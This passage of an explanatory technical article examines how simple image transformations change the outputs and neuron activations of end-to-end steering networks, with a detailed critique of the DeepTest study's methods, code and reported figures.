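# How blur, brightness, contrast, rotation and other single image transformations change the behaviour of steering networks, and why models differ

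## Steering networks, image transformations and measures of sensitivity

A steering network, or steering model, is a neural network that turns images from a car's front camera into steering commands. It learns from recorded images, each paired with the command a human driver applied at that moment, rather than from hand-written rules about lane markings or kerbs. Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs) until its output comes close to the human driver's. In 1989, Dean Pomerleau showed with a very small network named ALVINN that a system trained this way could steer a car on public roads. Many of the models that researchers test today descend from DAVE-2, a larger network that NVIDIA presented in 2016.

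A camera's picture of the same stretch of road changes when the sun goes behind a cloud, the lens loses focus or the mount slips by a degree or two. Testers imitate such changes by taking a recorded picture, called the seed image, and applying one defined operation to the whole of it, such as brightening, blurring or rotating. They then compare the model's steering commands for the two versions. The effect depends on the model as well as the transformation, so a change that barely affects one network's steering can change another's substantially.

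### From pixels to a steering command

*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes DAVE-2 as a network of nine layers. The input image consists of three planes of numbers, one for brightness and two for colour (the YUV format). The first layer rescales these numbers by a fixed rule that training does not change. The next five layers are convolutional. Each slides a set of small filters across its input, and at each position a filter multiplies the numbers it covers by its weights and adds up the products. An activation function then transforms the sum, most commonly ReLU, which turns negative values into zero. In the first three convolutional layers, the filters measure 5×5 and move two positions at a time, so each layer roughly halves the height and width of the image. In the last two, they measure 3×3 and move one position at a time.

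*End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) uses a close copy of this network. Its five convolutional layers shrink an input of 200×66 pixels to 98×31, 47×14, 22×5, 20×3 and finally 18×1 positions. The last of these layers has 64 filters, so 1,152 numbers represent the whole scene. Fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every number from the layer before, reduce these to 100, then 50, then 10, then a single output.

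The fisheye network has one more fully connected layer, of 1,164 units, in front of these. The extra layer alone holds 1.34 million weights, whereas Bojarski and colleagues report about 250 thousand parameters for the whole of DAVE-2, almost exactly the total without that layer. Other copies differ even more from the original, so two papers that report results for "DAVE-2" have not necessarily tested the same network. Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco (2025), in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems*, describe their DAVE-2 as having three convolutional and five fully connected layers, and it outputs a throttle command as well as steering. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026), in *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, used five convolutional and three fully connected layers, with much larger input images of 800×264 pixels.

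DAVE-2 outputs a single number, 1/r, where r is the radius in metres of the circle the car should follow. Driving straight means an infinite radius, which no network can output, but 1/r is then simply zero. It changes smoothly from negative values for left turns to positive values for right turns. A car with 3 metres between its axles must turn its front wheels about 1.7 degrees to follow a bend with a radius of 100 metres. Other models output this angle instead.

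Training minimises the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the network's commands and the reference commands. Pictures from a well-driven car rarely show how to get back from the edge of the lane, so NVIDIA's engineers created examples by altering the pictures they had, as Bojarski, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe in *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (PilotNet is the system's later name). They skewed the part of the picture below the horizon to imitate a car that had drifted sideways, and slid all the pixels left or right by the same amount to imitate a car pointing the wrong way. They then labelled each altered picture with a command that would bring the car back to the middle of the lane.

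In image editing, the first of these operations is called a shear and the second a translation. Neither rotates the image; when the engineers write "rotations", they mean rotations of the car. They deliberately trained DAVE-2 to give a different command for a translated image, so a test that treated every such difference as a fault would penalise intended behaviour.

DAVE-2 is a convolutional neural network (CNN). Each filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so a lane marking produces the same response wherever it appears, and the network needs far fewer weights than a fully connected one. A unit in the first convolutional layer depends on a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, and a unit in the fifth depends on a patch of 61 × 61 pixels. Only the fully connected layers use the full width of the image.

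A CNN like this handles each frame on its own. A network with long short-term memory, or LSTM, carries an internal state from frame to frame, and learned gates set how much of the old state to keep and how much new input to add. Its inventors designed it to keep the training signal from fading or blowing up over long sequences, as it tends to in simpler recurrent networks. In steering models the LSTM usually sits on top of a CNN. In Chauffeur, an entry in a steering competition run by the online school Udacity, a CNN condenses each frame to 100 numbers and an LSTM reads those numbers for 100 consecutive frames (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017). A network in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction* (2022) uses sequences of five frames. If a tester alters one frame in a sequence of 100, the other 99 still carry the original information.

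A vision transformer, or ViT, cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels on a side, and turns each into a list of numbers, usually with a code for its position. Each layer then updates every patch with a weighted mixture of all the patches, an operation called attention. The weights depend on the picture, because the layer computes them from a "query" and a "key" for each patch. The larger the product of one patch's query with another's key, the more the second patch contributes to the first one's mixture. A patch at the bottom left can therefore draw on one at the top right in the first layer, which a 5×5 filter cannot do.

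### Seven ways to alter a picture

Tian and colleagues built DeepTest, a tool for finding which neurons each image change activates and which changes make a model steer wrongly. It uses seven simple transformations, each at ten settings. Brightness, contrast and blur change the values of pixels, while translation, scaling, shear and rotation move them. In the table, I is the value of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a semicolon separates the two rows of a matrix.

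| Transformation | Rule | DeepTest's settings |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | I′ = I + β | β from 10 to 100 |
| Contrast | I′ = α × I | α from 1.2 to 3.0 |
| Blur | I′ = average of I and neighbouring values | four kinds of filter, 3×3 pixels and up |
| Translation | [1 0 tx; 0 1 ty] | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes |
| Scaling | [sx 0 0; 0 sy 0] | factors from 1.5 to 6 |
| Shear | [1 sx 0; sy 1 0] | sx from −0.1 to −1.0, sy = 0 |
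| Rotation | [cos q −sin q 0; sin q cos q 0] | q from 3 to 30 degrees |

A row of four pixels is enough to show what the first group does. Suppose their values are 100, 100, 180 and 180, with the step of 80 in the middle, which might be where grey asphalt meets a painted line. Each operation below starts from this row.

Adding 50 to a row of pixels with values 100, 100, 180, 180 gives 150, 150, 230, 230, which is lighter throughout but still has a step of 80. Multiplying the original values by 1.2 gives 120, 120, 216, 216. The step grows to 96, but the average also rises from 140 to 168, so DeepTest's "contrast" is partly a change of brightness. Changing contrast alone would stretch the values about their average, to 92, 92, 188, 188. A three-pixel average replaces each original value with the mean of itself and its two neighbours. If the end values repeat beyond the border, the result is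 100, 127, 153, 180, which has the same average brightness as the original but a ramp in place of the edge.

The early layers of a steering network detect edges, among other things. A filter that subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour would give 80 at the edge in the original row, 96 after the contrast change and about 27 after the blur. It would still give 80 in the brightened row, because adding the same constant to both pixels doesn't change the difference between them.

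This holds only while the values stay at or below 255, the maximum in an ordinary 8-bit image. Adding 100 to the row would give 200, 200, 280, 280, but image software normally clips the excess, which leaves 200, 200, 255, 255 and a step of 55. Multiplying the row by 2.55 or more brings every value to 255, so the painted line disappears. DeepTest's three strongest contrast settings (2.6, 2.8 and 3.0) are all above that factor. A strong setting can therefore destroy information that a weak setting of the same transformation preserves.

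In the second group, the matrix acts on a pixel's coordinates. With rows [a b c; d e f], it moves the pixel at (x, y) to x′ = ax + by + c and y′ = dx + ey + f. Translation moves every pixel by the same amount. Shear moves each row by a different amount, so a pixel in row 100 moves 10 pixels left when sx = −0.1 and 100 pixels left when sx = −1.0. Scaling changes the size of the image, but a steering network accepts only one input size. Software can crop the enlarged image, which removes part of the road, or shrink it back to the original size, which undoes most of the scaling.

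Rotation moves pixels more the further they are from the centre of rotation. Rotating a picture by an angle q moves a pixel at distance d from that centre by 2d × sin(q/2). If a 320-pixel-wide picture turns about its own centre, a pixel 160 pixels away moves 8.4 pixels for a rotation of 3 degrees and 82.8 pixels for 30 degrees. The matrix in the table, as written, instead turns the picture about the point (0, 0), which image software places in the top left corner. Turning it about its centre requires a compensating shift in the third column. Without that shift, the middle of a 320×240 picture would move about 104 pixels at 30 degrees, and the test would combine rotation and translation.

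### Measuring the reaction

Output sensitivity is how much the steering command changes when the transformed image replaces the seed image, or |f(T(I)) − f(I)|, where f is the model, T is the transformation and I is the seed image. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues, 2017) measured it for translation on a sample of 200 images, plotting the median change in PilotNet's output against the size of a sideways pixel shift. PilotNet's high sensitivity to translation came mainly from the features that should determine steering. Shifting only the regions with the most influence on the steering, mainly lane markings, road edges and other cars, changed the output linearly and by nearly as much as shifting the whole image. Shifting only the background had a much smaller effect.

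Another measure compares the model's output with the human driver's command, and it can disagree with output sensitivity. Suppose the driver steers 2 degrees, and the model outputs 4 degrees for the seed image and 2 degrees for a blurred copy. Output sensitivity is 2 degrees, but the blur has removed the error. The result also depends on how deviations are averaged. Ten deviations of 1 degree have the same mean absolute deviation as one deviation of 10 degrees and nine of zero, but the MSE is 1 in the first case and 10 in the second.

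Activation sensitivity is how much a transformation changes the activity of the units inside a network. The usual measure is neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold. Tian and colleagues scale each neuron's output by the outputs of its layer and set the threshold at 0.2. A convolutional filter produces a map of values, so they average the map to one number first. For an LSTM, they count a neuron separately at each step of the sequence.

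Coverage measures how many neurons are active, but not which ones. Jaccard distance compares the sets of active neurons, and equals one minus the size of their overlap divided by the size of their union. Suppose a blurred image activates neurons 1, 2, 3 and 4 in a network of ten, and a rotated copy activates 3, 4, 5 and 6. Coverage is 40 per cent both times, but the sets share only two of the six neurons in their union, so the Jaccard distance is 1 − 2/6, or 0.67. Neither measure captures changes in activation that stay on one side of the threshold. A rise from 0.19 to 0.21 counts as a change because it crosses the threshold, while a much larger rise from 0.25 to 0.9 does not count.

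The tests described so far are open-loop, which means that the model receives recorded images and its output for one does not affect the next. In a closed-loop test, the model drives in a simulator or on a road, so each error changes the later camera images. NVIDIA's simulator for DAVE-2 runs a closed-loop test on recorded video. It feeds a frame to the network, applies the resulting steering command to a mathematical model of the car, and then warps the next recorded frame to look as it would from the car's new position. When the virtual car strays more than a metre from the centre of its lane, the simulator counts an intervention and puts the car back.

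Whether an error matters in a closed loop depends heavily on how long it lasts. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, derive the sideways drift from a constant steering error Δδ (in radians) held for T seconds at speed v, on a car with wheelbase L:

y = v² × T² × Δδ / (2L)

Their simulated car travels at 8.94 metres per second, has a wheelbase of 3.005 metres and has 0.668 metres to spare on either side within its lane. A constant steering error of one degree moves it 0.23 metres in one second and 0.93 metres in two, which takes it out of the lane. An error that alternates between plus and minus one degree at every frame would largely cancel out, yet both errors have the same MSE in an open-loop test. In 2026, Lambertenghi and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch between tests on recorded data and driving with a real Volkswagen. Some changes to the camera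 image that looked mild on recorded data made the car leave its lane, while others that had a strong effect on recorded data did little visible harm on the road.

### No common unit of severity

To compare which transformation affects a model most, researchers have to choose how strongly to apply each one. This is difficult because brightness levels and degrees of rotation have no common unit. DeepTest's mildest brightness setting is 10 and its mildest rotation is 3 degrees, but nothing about roads or cameras makes these two changes equally strong.

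The range of settings tested can determine which transformation appears to affect a model most. In a hypothetical model, steering moves 0.05 degrees for each unit of added brightness and 0.3 degrees for each degree of rotation. Averaged over DeepTest's ten settings for each transformation, brightness moves the steering command by 2.75 degrees and rotation by 4.95. If the rotations were halved, to between 1.5 and 15 degrees, their average effect would fall to 2.48 degrees, less than that of brightness.

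Researchers have tried to put the transformations on one scale. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a dataset of degraded driving clips, uses the same five severity values, from 0.08 to 0.75, for all twelve of its types of degradation. But each type converts that value into a different parameter, such as a kernel size for motion blur or an exposure shift for lighting, so the same value does not guarantee equal damage across types. For their 2025 benchmark, Lambertenghi and colleagues strengthened each change until they could no longer understand the scene, took the level just before that as the maximum and divided the range into five equal steps. This ties severity to something observable, but a network may stop coping at a different level than a person does. They excluded rotation and shear, arguing that such distortion can make a valid driving command impossible even for a human.

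Another option is to measure the distance between the altered picture and the original, for example as the mean absolute change per pixel. In the row of four pixels, adding 50 scores 50, the contrast change 28 and the blur about 13. Shifting the row one pixel to the right gives 100, 100, 100, 180, which scores 20, the same as adding 20 to every pixel. On bare asphalt without the painted line, the same shift would score zero. The brightness change that scores the same as a given shift therefore depends on what is in the picture.

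Closely matched images can still produce different steering. Ghalan and colleagues imitated their simulator's fog with a standard optical formula, which reproduced the fog images reasonably well (R² of 0.848 over the road area). Their network reacted far more strongly to the imitation than to the simulator's own fog, and they abandoned the formula.

Comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons between transformations. If two models receive the same pictures rotated by the same ten angles, a tester can tell which model's steering changes more without having to equate degrees of rotation with units of brightness. If one model reacts more to rotation than to brightness changes and the other does the reverse under identical settings, the models do differ, although either order might change under different settings.

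## DeepTest: which neurons each transformation activates

Bojarski and colleagues had measured one network's response to one transformation, the sideways shift. In 2018, Tian and colleagues published DeepTest, a much broader study. They applied seven transformations to recorded road pictures, ran three steering models on the results and noted which neurons each picture activated. Testers of ordinary software try to run every branch of a program at least once. A neural network has no written branches, so Tian and colleagues tried to activate as many of its neurons as possible. As far as they knew, DeepTest was the first systematic, automated tool for testing the networks that drive cars.

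### Three models from one competition

The models came from the Udacity steering competition, where Rambo finished second, Chauffeur third and Epoch sixth. Tian and colleagues picked them because all three run on Keras, the software library their tool supported. The study's public code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, shows how each model prepares the 640×480 camera frames.

Epoch is the simplest, a single CNN with 2,500 neurons that turns one frame into one steering angle. It discards the top 200 rows of the frame and resizes the rest to 128×128 pixels. Its developers had not published the trained weights, so Tian and colleagues trained a copy from the developers' instructions. The copy's error was 0.10, compared with a reported 0.08 for the original. Tian and colleagues call these figures MSEs, but ARiSE-Lab's script takes the square root before printing the result as "mse".

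Chauffeur consists of a CNN with 1,427 neurons and an LSTM with 513. It halves the frame to 320×240 pixels, keeps the lower half and equalises the histogram, spreading the brightness values over the full range. The LSTM takes the CNN's output for the latest 100 frames. In the code, that output is 8,960 numbers per frame, not the 100 that the paper's wording suggests.

Rambo merges the outputs of three parallel CNNs in a final layer. Two of them, S1 and S2, follow NVIDIA's DAVE-2 and have 1,625 and 3,801 neurons. The third, S3, has 13,473 neurons and follows a steering model from comma.ai, a company that develops driver-assistance systems. All three receive two images of the differences between frames instead of an ordinary picture of the road. To make these images, Rambo converts three consecutive frames to greyscale, shrinks them to 256×192 pixels and subtracts each from the next. It then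 rescales the differences from a range of −255 to 255 to a range of 0 to 255, so a pixel that did not change between frames has a value of 127 and one that went from white to black has a value of 0.

### Counting neurons in 70,000 pictures

Tian and colleagues applied each of the seven transformations at ten settings to 1,000 seed images, producing 70,000 new images. They counted the active neurons for each new image and compared the count with that for its seed image.

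Before comparing each neuron's output with the threshold of 0.2, ARiSE-Lab's code subtracts the lowest value in the layer and divides by the layer's range, so the lowest value becomes 0 and the highest 1. For example, a filter whose map averages 15 in a layer with values from 0 to 100 scores 0.15 and counts as inactive. If a transformation lowers the layer's peak to 60 and leaves this filter unchanged, the filter scores 0.25 and counts as active. Coverage can therefore rise without any neuron responding more strongly. In a layer with values from −1 to 1, even an output of zero scales to 0.5 and counts as active.

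The table gives the median number of additional active neurons for each transformation, with the percentage increase over the seed image in brackets. The last row is an estimate, calculated by dividing the increases by their percentages.

| Transformation | Chauffeur CNN | Chauffeur LSTM | Epoch | Rambo S1 | Rambo S2 | Rambo S3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100 (67%) | 1 (0.2%) | 113 (269%) | 67 (14%) | 104 (24%) | 585 (66%) |
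| Contrast | 120 (80%) | 1 (0.2%) | 75 (179%) | 47 (10%) | 100 (23%) | 159 (18%) |
| Blur | 41 (28%) | 0 (0%) | 9 (21%) | 18 (4%) | 23 (5%) | 269.5 (31%) |
| Translation | 147 (99%) | 1 (0.2%) | 65 (155%) | 143 (29%) | 167 (38%) | 2,315.5 (263%) |
| Scaling | 1 (0.67%) | 0 (0%) | 39 (93%) | 2 (0.41%) | 5 (1%) | 32 (4%) |
| Shear | 168 (113%) | 1 (0.2%) | 167 (398%) | 48 (10%) | 132 (30%) | 1,472 (167%) |
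| Rotation | 199 (134%) | 2 (0.39%) | 81 (193%) | 70 (14%) | 13 (3%) | 786.5 (89%) |
| *Neurons in the network* | 1,427 | 513 | 2,500 | 1,625 | 3,801 | 13,473 |
| *Active on a seed image* | about 149 | about 510 | about 42 | about 490 | about 440 | about 880 |

In all five CNNs, the largest increase comes from a transformation that moves pixels: rotation in Chauffeur, shear in Epoch and translation in all three parts of Rambo. Scaling has the smallest effect in every CNN except Epoch, where blur does. The order in between varies a good deal, with brightness second in Epoch but fifth in Chauffeur's CNN.

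The transformations hardly change which neurons are active in Chauffeur's LSTM. Tian and colleagues attribute this to the LSTM's memory of earlier frames, but about 510 of its 513 neurons are already active on a seed image, so almost none are left to activate.

The percentages depend heavily on how many neurons the seed image activates. Shear activates 167 more neurons in Epoch and 168 more in Chauffeur's CNN, but the increase is 398 per cent in Epoch and 113 per cent in Chauffeur because a seed image activates only about 42 neurons in Epoch. As a share of the whole network, the extra neurons amount to 6.7 per cent of Epoch and 11.8 per cent of Chauffeur's CNN, so the largest percentage in the table does not prove that Epoch is the most sensitive model.

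Each median also covers all ten settings, so the 134 per cent for rotation in Chauffeur's CNN includes pictures turned by anything from 3 to 30 degrees. The paper doesn't break the results down by setting, but it does mark effect sizes with Cohen's d, which divides the difference between two averages by the spread of the values. By that measure, translation has a large effect in every CNN, while rotation has only a small effect in Rambo's S3, despite a median increase of 89 per cent. This suggests that the increase varied widely between pictures.

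### Different neurons, or only more of them?

These counts do not show which neurons are active, so Tian and colleagues also took every pair of transformations, applied each to the same seed image, and measured the Jaccard distance between the two sets of activated neurons.

DeepTest misprints the distance formula, with the overlap of the two sets as both numerator and denominator, so the fraction is always 1 and the distance always 0. The denominator should be the union. DeepTest reports nonzero distances, so the error is presumably only in the printed formula.

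Another fault is that the caption names six networks but lists seven medians: 0.53, 0.002, 0.67, 0.12, 0.17, 0.30 and 0.65. If the values follow the order of the names, 0.53 belongs to Chauffeur's CNN and 0.002 to its LSTM. The LSTM value fits the text, which says that the LSTM is the only network in which different transformations do not activate different neurons. It also fits the estimate of 510 active neurons, since a difference of one neuron in 510 gives a distance of 0.002. That leaves five values for four networks, Epoch and Rambo's three. The caption does not show which value is surplus, so assigning 0.67 to Epoch, for instance, would be a guess.

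Even with the uncertainty about the labels, the distances show that the choice of transformation largely determines which neurons become active in some of these networks and makes little difference in others. At a distance of 0.12, two transformed pictures share 88 per cent of the neurons that either activates, while at 0.67 they share a third. But these distances compare transformed pictures with each other, not with the seed image, so a large distance between blur and rotation doesn't show which of the two moved the activations further from those for the seed image.

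### Coverage by many pictures together

A single seed image activates about 880 of the 13,473 neurons in Rambo's S3, or 6.5 per cent. Translation raises coverage by 263 per cent per picture, so a translated picture may activate more than 3,000. But different road scenes activate different neurons, and the 100 untransformed seed images together already activate 13,008, or 97 per cent. Almost every neuron that a translated picture activates was therefore already active for some other scene. When Tian and colleagues added all 7,000 transformed versions of the seed images, the total rose by only 72 neurons.

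The other CNNs had more neurons left to activate. The table shows the share of neurons activated by the 100 seed images alone, by the seed images plus the 7,000 transformed images, and by a guided search that combines transformations.

| Network | Seed images | With single transformations | With guided search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur CNN | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo S1 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
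| Rambo S2 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo S3 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search picks two transformations with random settings and applies both to a seed image. If the result activates a neuron that no earlier image has activated, the search keeps it and uses it as the next starting point. It also queues the two transformations to try again before others. After a set number of failed attempts (ten in the code), it returns to an earlier image. The search kept 254 images for Chauffeur's CNN, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. These totals are far below 7,000, but they exclude the images it tried and rejected.

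Tian and colleagues summarise the gain over the seed images as around 100 per cent, but the five networks' gains of 90, 104, 47, 134 and 1.1 per cent average 75. Combining transformations may not account for all of the gain, because ARiSE-Lab's search scripts use different settings from the main experiment. The scripts can darken a picture, reduce its contrast or rotate it in the opposite direction, and the 7,000 pictures include none of these changes.

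A further problem with the script for Chauffeur is that it restores the original picture before applying the second transformation, so each attempt contains only one transformation instead of two. The transformation from the queue is always the one lost, because it is applied first. If the published 88 per cent came from this script, it resulted from a random search over single changes. These changes can still accumulate, because each kept picture becomes the next starting point.

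### What the networks received

ARiSE-Lab's code rotates each picture about its centre, and at a scale of 6 it enlarges the whole 640×480 frame to 3,840×2,880 pixels without cropping it. If the code matches the version behind the published figures, this is what happened to the pictures in the main experiment. The printed matrices would instead rotate and enlarge each picture about its top left corner. At the same scale, with the frame size unchanged, the scaling matrix would leave only the top left 107×80 pixels, which are one thirty-sixth of the picture and most likely show no road.

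Chauffeur and Rambo then shrink the enlarged frame to their usual input size, so their networks receive almost the same picture as before. This explains why scaling activates only 0 to 32 additional neurons in them.

Epoch first discards the top 200 rows, however large the frame is. Those rows are 42 per cent of the original frame's height but only 7 per cent at a scale of 6, so most of the upper part of the scene, which Epoch normally does not receive, stays in the picture. The part that normally fills all 128 rows of the input is squeezed into the lowest 80. Epoch's 93 per cent increase is a response to this different crop. No model in the experiment received a magnified view of the road at any scale.

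Shear, translation and rotation leave empty areas, which the software fills with black. At the strongest shear, the bottom row of a camera frame moves 480 pixels to the left. Black then covers 56 per cent of the lower half of the frame, the only part that Chauffeur uses. A point on the road in the middle of row 400 ends up 80 pixels outside the picture. Some of the high coverage after shear may therefore be a response to the black area or its sharp diagonal edge, and we cannot tell from the counts how much is due to the displaced road instead.

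The same settings are much harsher for Rambo because the code applies translation, shear and rotation to the small difference images instead of the camera frames. A shift of 100 pixels is 16 per cent of the width of a camera frame but 39 per cent of the width of a difference image. Because the shift also goes downwards, it leaves 71 per cent of Rambo's input empty, compared with 33 per cent of a full camera frame. The empty area is filled with 0, which in a difference image stands for a pixel that turned from white to black. Most of Rambo's input at this setting therefore represents a sudden darkening that no camera movement would cause. The 263 per cent increase in S3 was measured partly on such images.

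Contrast has a similar side effect in Rambo. An unchanged pixel has a value of 127, and multiplying it by 2.2 or more pushes it past the maximum of 255. So at half of the ten settings, a pixel that stayed the same is indistinguishable in Rambo's input from one that became lighter.

The brightness transformation differs even more between the models. For Epoch, the code separates the three colour channels and adds the same amount to each. For Chauffeur and Rambo, it passes the whole image and a single number to the add function of OpenCV, an image-processing library. OpenCV's Python interface adds a single number to the first channel only, so Chauffeur's pictures would have turned bluer rather than evenly lighter, and only one of Rambo's two difference images would have changed. The "brightness" row of the table covers three different operations. Even brightening would probably have affected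 Chauffeur and Rambo less, since Chauffeur's histogram equalisation removes most of it and Rambo's subtraction cancels it when all three frames brighten equally.

The blur settings, by contrast, are mild. They are averaging filters up to 6×6 pixels, Gaussian filters (weighted averages that favour the centre) up to 7×7, and median and bilateral filters, which are designed to smooth a picture while keeping its edges. Epoch then shrinks the picture's width from 640 to 128 pixels, so a 7-pixel filter spans less than 1.5 pixels of Epoch's input. The low increase of 21 per cent is therefore weak evidence that Epoch would tolerate a badly focused lens.

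The main experiment also varies each transformation in only one direction. Brightness and contrast only increase, so none of the 70,000 pictures imitate dusk or a tunnel. Translation only shifts the image right and down, shear only slants it to the left, and rotation only turns it anticlockwise. A network that reacts strongly to darkening or to a clockwise tilt would not stand out in these results.

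The models did not share the same seed images either. Tian and colleagues write that they chose the 1,000 images at random, but the scripts select fixed frames: 1,000 consecutive ones for Chauffeur, and every fifth frame from a longer stretch for Epoch and Rambo. The paper also gives an activation threshold of 0.2 for all models, but the scripts use 0.2 only for Epoch and Rambo, with 0.1 for Chauffeur's CNN and 0.4 for its LSTM. A lower threshold counts more neurons as activated, which may explain part of the difference between Chauffeur's CNN and Epoch.

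The comparison among Rambo's three networks avoids these problems, because they receive the same input values and the code applies the same threshold to each. Rotation activates an additional 4.3 per cent of all neurons in S1, 0.3 per cent in S2 and 5.8 per cent in S3. S1 and S2 both follow DAVE-2, yet the increase in S1 is more than ten times that in S2. This difference must come from one or more of the layers, the trained weights and the way scaling a layer's outputs affects the count of activated neurons.

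## DeepTest: which transformations cause steering errors

An image can activate hundreds of extra neurons and still produce the right steering command, so Tian and colleagues also checked the commands. In their main count, the seven simple transformations caused 330 errors, 144 of them from brightness changes. But the count depends heavily on two thresholds, and for some transformations it is unclear what the right command is.

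### Judging a command without a correct answer

The recording includes the human driver's steering angle for every seed image. No driver reacted to the blurred or rotated copies, so they have no reference angle. Software testers often have no known correct output to compare against, and can instead check a metamorphic relation, a rule for how outputs for related inputs should compare. Tian and colleagues give the example of a program p that adds two numbers. A tester who doesn't know the sum of a and b can still check that p(a, b) equals p(a, 0) + p(b, 0).

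For steering, the simplest relation would be that the altered picture and the seed image must produce the same angle. This is too strict, because a car can safely take slightly different angles on the same piece of road. The study therefore allows a margin, which depends on how accurate the model is on unaltered pictures:

(label − prediction)² ≤ λ × MSE on the original images

The label is the human driver's steering angle for the seed image, and the prediction is the model's angle for the altered copy. The tester chooses λ, and a lower value catches more real errors but also flags more harmless differences.

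The formula compares the model's output with the driver's angle, so it does not measure how much a transformation changes that output. Suppose the limit is 3.4 degrees and the driver went straight ahead. A model that steers 3.2 degrees left on the seed image and 3.6 degrees left on a blurred copy breaks the rule, although the blur changed its output by only 0.4 degrees. A model that steers 3 degrees left on the seed image and 3 degrees right on the copy passes, although its output changed by 6 degrees.

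### How large an error the rule allows

The paper lists the models' errors on unaltered pictures as mean squared errors (MSEs) of 0.06 for Chauffeur, 0.05 for Rambo and 0.10 for Epoch. Epoch's figure is actually a root-mean-square error (RMSE), the square root of an MSE, and so are the other two, because ARiSE-Lab's scripts calculate all three in the same way. The paper also lists the developers' own figures as "reported MSE", but these are almost certainly RMSEs too, because Udacity ranked the competition entries by RMSE.

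According to Tian and colleagues, the steering angle in these data never exceeds 25 degrees to either side, and they divide it by 25 to scale it to between −1 and 1. Chauffeur's 0.06 is therefore a typical error of 1.5 degrees, and its true MSE is 0.06², or 0.0036. With λ = 5, the squared error may reach 0.018, which corresponds to an error of 0.134, or 3.4 degrees. If 0.06 were the MSE, the limit would be 0.3 and the permitted error 13.7 degrees, more than half the maximum angle.

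| Model | Reported error | Permitted at λ = 5, error read as RMSE | Permitted at λ = 5, error read as MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur | 0.06 | 3.4° | 13.7° |
| Rambo | 0.05 | 2.8° | 12.5° |
| Epoch | 0.10 | 5.6° | 17.7° |

DeepTest allows the widest error margin for Epoch, the least accurate model. An error of 4 degrees counts against Chauffeur and Rambo but not Epoch, so Epoch's error totals look better than they would under a common limit.

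Someone may still have put the printed value of 0.06 into the formula without squaring it. ARiSE-Lab's README lists a folder for the metamorphic tests, but the folder is missing from the code listing, so the code cannot show whether this happened.

The conversion to degrees is uncertain too. The accuracy scripts compare each prediction directly with the car's logged steering-wheel angle, without dividing by 25. If the log is in radians, the usual unit in robotics software, an error of 0.134 is 7.7 degrees at the steering wheel. A steering wheel typically turns about 15 times as far as the front wheels, so the front wheels would be off by only half a degree. In the simulated car of Ghalan and colleagues, a constant error of that size makes the car drift just under half a metre in two seconds. The degrees below follow the paper's scale.

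### The 330 errors

Tian and colleagues did not count errors at every setting. When a picture has turned by 30 degrees, they argue, the driver's angle may no longer be the right one. They therefore kept a setting only if the model's average error stayed close to its average error on the original pictures:

|MSE at this setting − MSE on the original images| ≤ ε

The breakdown by model uses λ = 5 and ε = 0.03. A dash marks a cell with no errors.

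| Transformation | Chauffeur | Epoch | Rambo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 97 | 32 | 15 | 144 |
| Translation | 21 | 35 | – | 56 |
| Contrast | 31 | 12 | – | 43 |
| Blur | 3 | 27 | 11 | 41 |
| Shear | – | – | 23 | 23 |
| Rotation | – | 13 | – | 13 |
| Scaling | – | 10 | – | 10 |
| *Total* | 152 | 129 | 49 | 330 |

Brightness changes caused the most errors in Chauffeur, translation in Epoch and shear in Rambo. Brightness has the highest total mainly because of Chauffeur's 97 errors. But if the error count used the same code as the neuron count, Chauffeur's "brighter" images were bluer instead, and only one of Rambo's two input images changed. In that case, Epoch's 32 brightness errors are the only ones caused by uniform brightening, and Epoch made slightly more errors on translated images.

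Some of the errors may have little to do with the transformation. DeepTest's blur filters are so small that they hardly alter Epoch's input, yet Epoch has 27 blur errors. If Epoch already steers badly on a seed image, it can break the rule at all ten blur settings, so as few as three such images could account for all 27 errors.

### Why an empty cell does not prove robustness

The filter can leave a table cell empty even when the model has a severe weakness there. Suppose two settings are each applied to 1,000 pictures, and the model has Chauffeur's original MSE of 0.0036. The first setting puts the model 5 degrees off on every picture. That is 0.2 on the paper's scale, which gives an MSE of 0.04. Because this differs from the original MSE by more than 0.03, the filter drops the setting and all 1,000 errors. The second setting causes the same error on only 100 pictures and doesn't affect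 the rest. Its MSE is about 0.007, so the filter keeps it and the table gains 100 errors.

The table therefore counts occasional large errors at settings that do little harm on average. For example, Rambo's cell for translation is empty, although 71 per cent of its input was blank at the strongest setting and its steering is unlikely to have stayed accurate there. Probably the filter removed the harsher settings and Rambo steered accurately at the mild ones.

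The paper does not list which settings passed the filter, so readers cannot convert the counts into error rates. For example, Chauffeur's 97 brightness errors give a rate of about 1 per cent if all ten brightness settings passed, which would mean 10,000 pictures, but 9.7 per cent if only one passed.

Scaling has empty cells for a different reason, because Chauffeur and Rambo received almost the same image at every scale as they did without scaling. These empty cells suggest that hardly any seed image broke the rule by itself, and that most of the errors listed for these two models came from the transformations.

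None of the seed images failed, which is a little surprising. If a model's errors followed a bell curve, about 25 in every 1,000 would exceed the limit at λ = 5, which is √5 times the RMSE. The seed images may come from an easier stretch of road than the whole test set, the study may have left out pictures whose seed image already failed, or the limit may have been looser than 3.4 degrees.

Tian and colleagues also reported an MSE of 0.41 for the pictures that broke the rule and 0.035 for their seed images. If these are true MSEs, the typical errors are 16 and 4.7 degrees. The errors on the seed images would then have exceeded Chauffeur's and Rambo's limits on average, which does not fit the empty scaling cells. It seems more likely that the two figures are mislabelled RMSEs, like the ones for the models, which would make the errors about 10 and 0.9 degrees.

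### How the thresholds change the count

The total for the simple transformations changes enormously with λ and ε:

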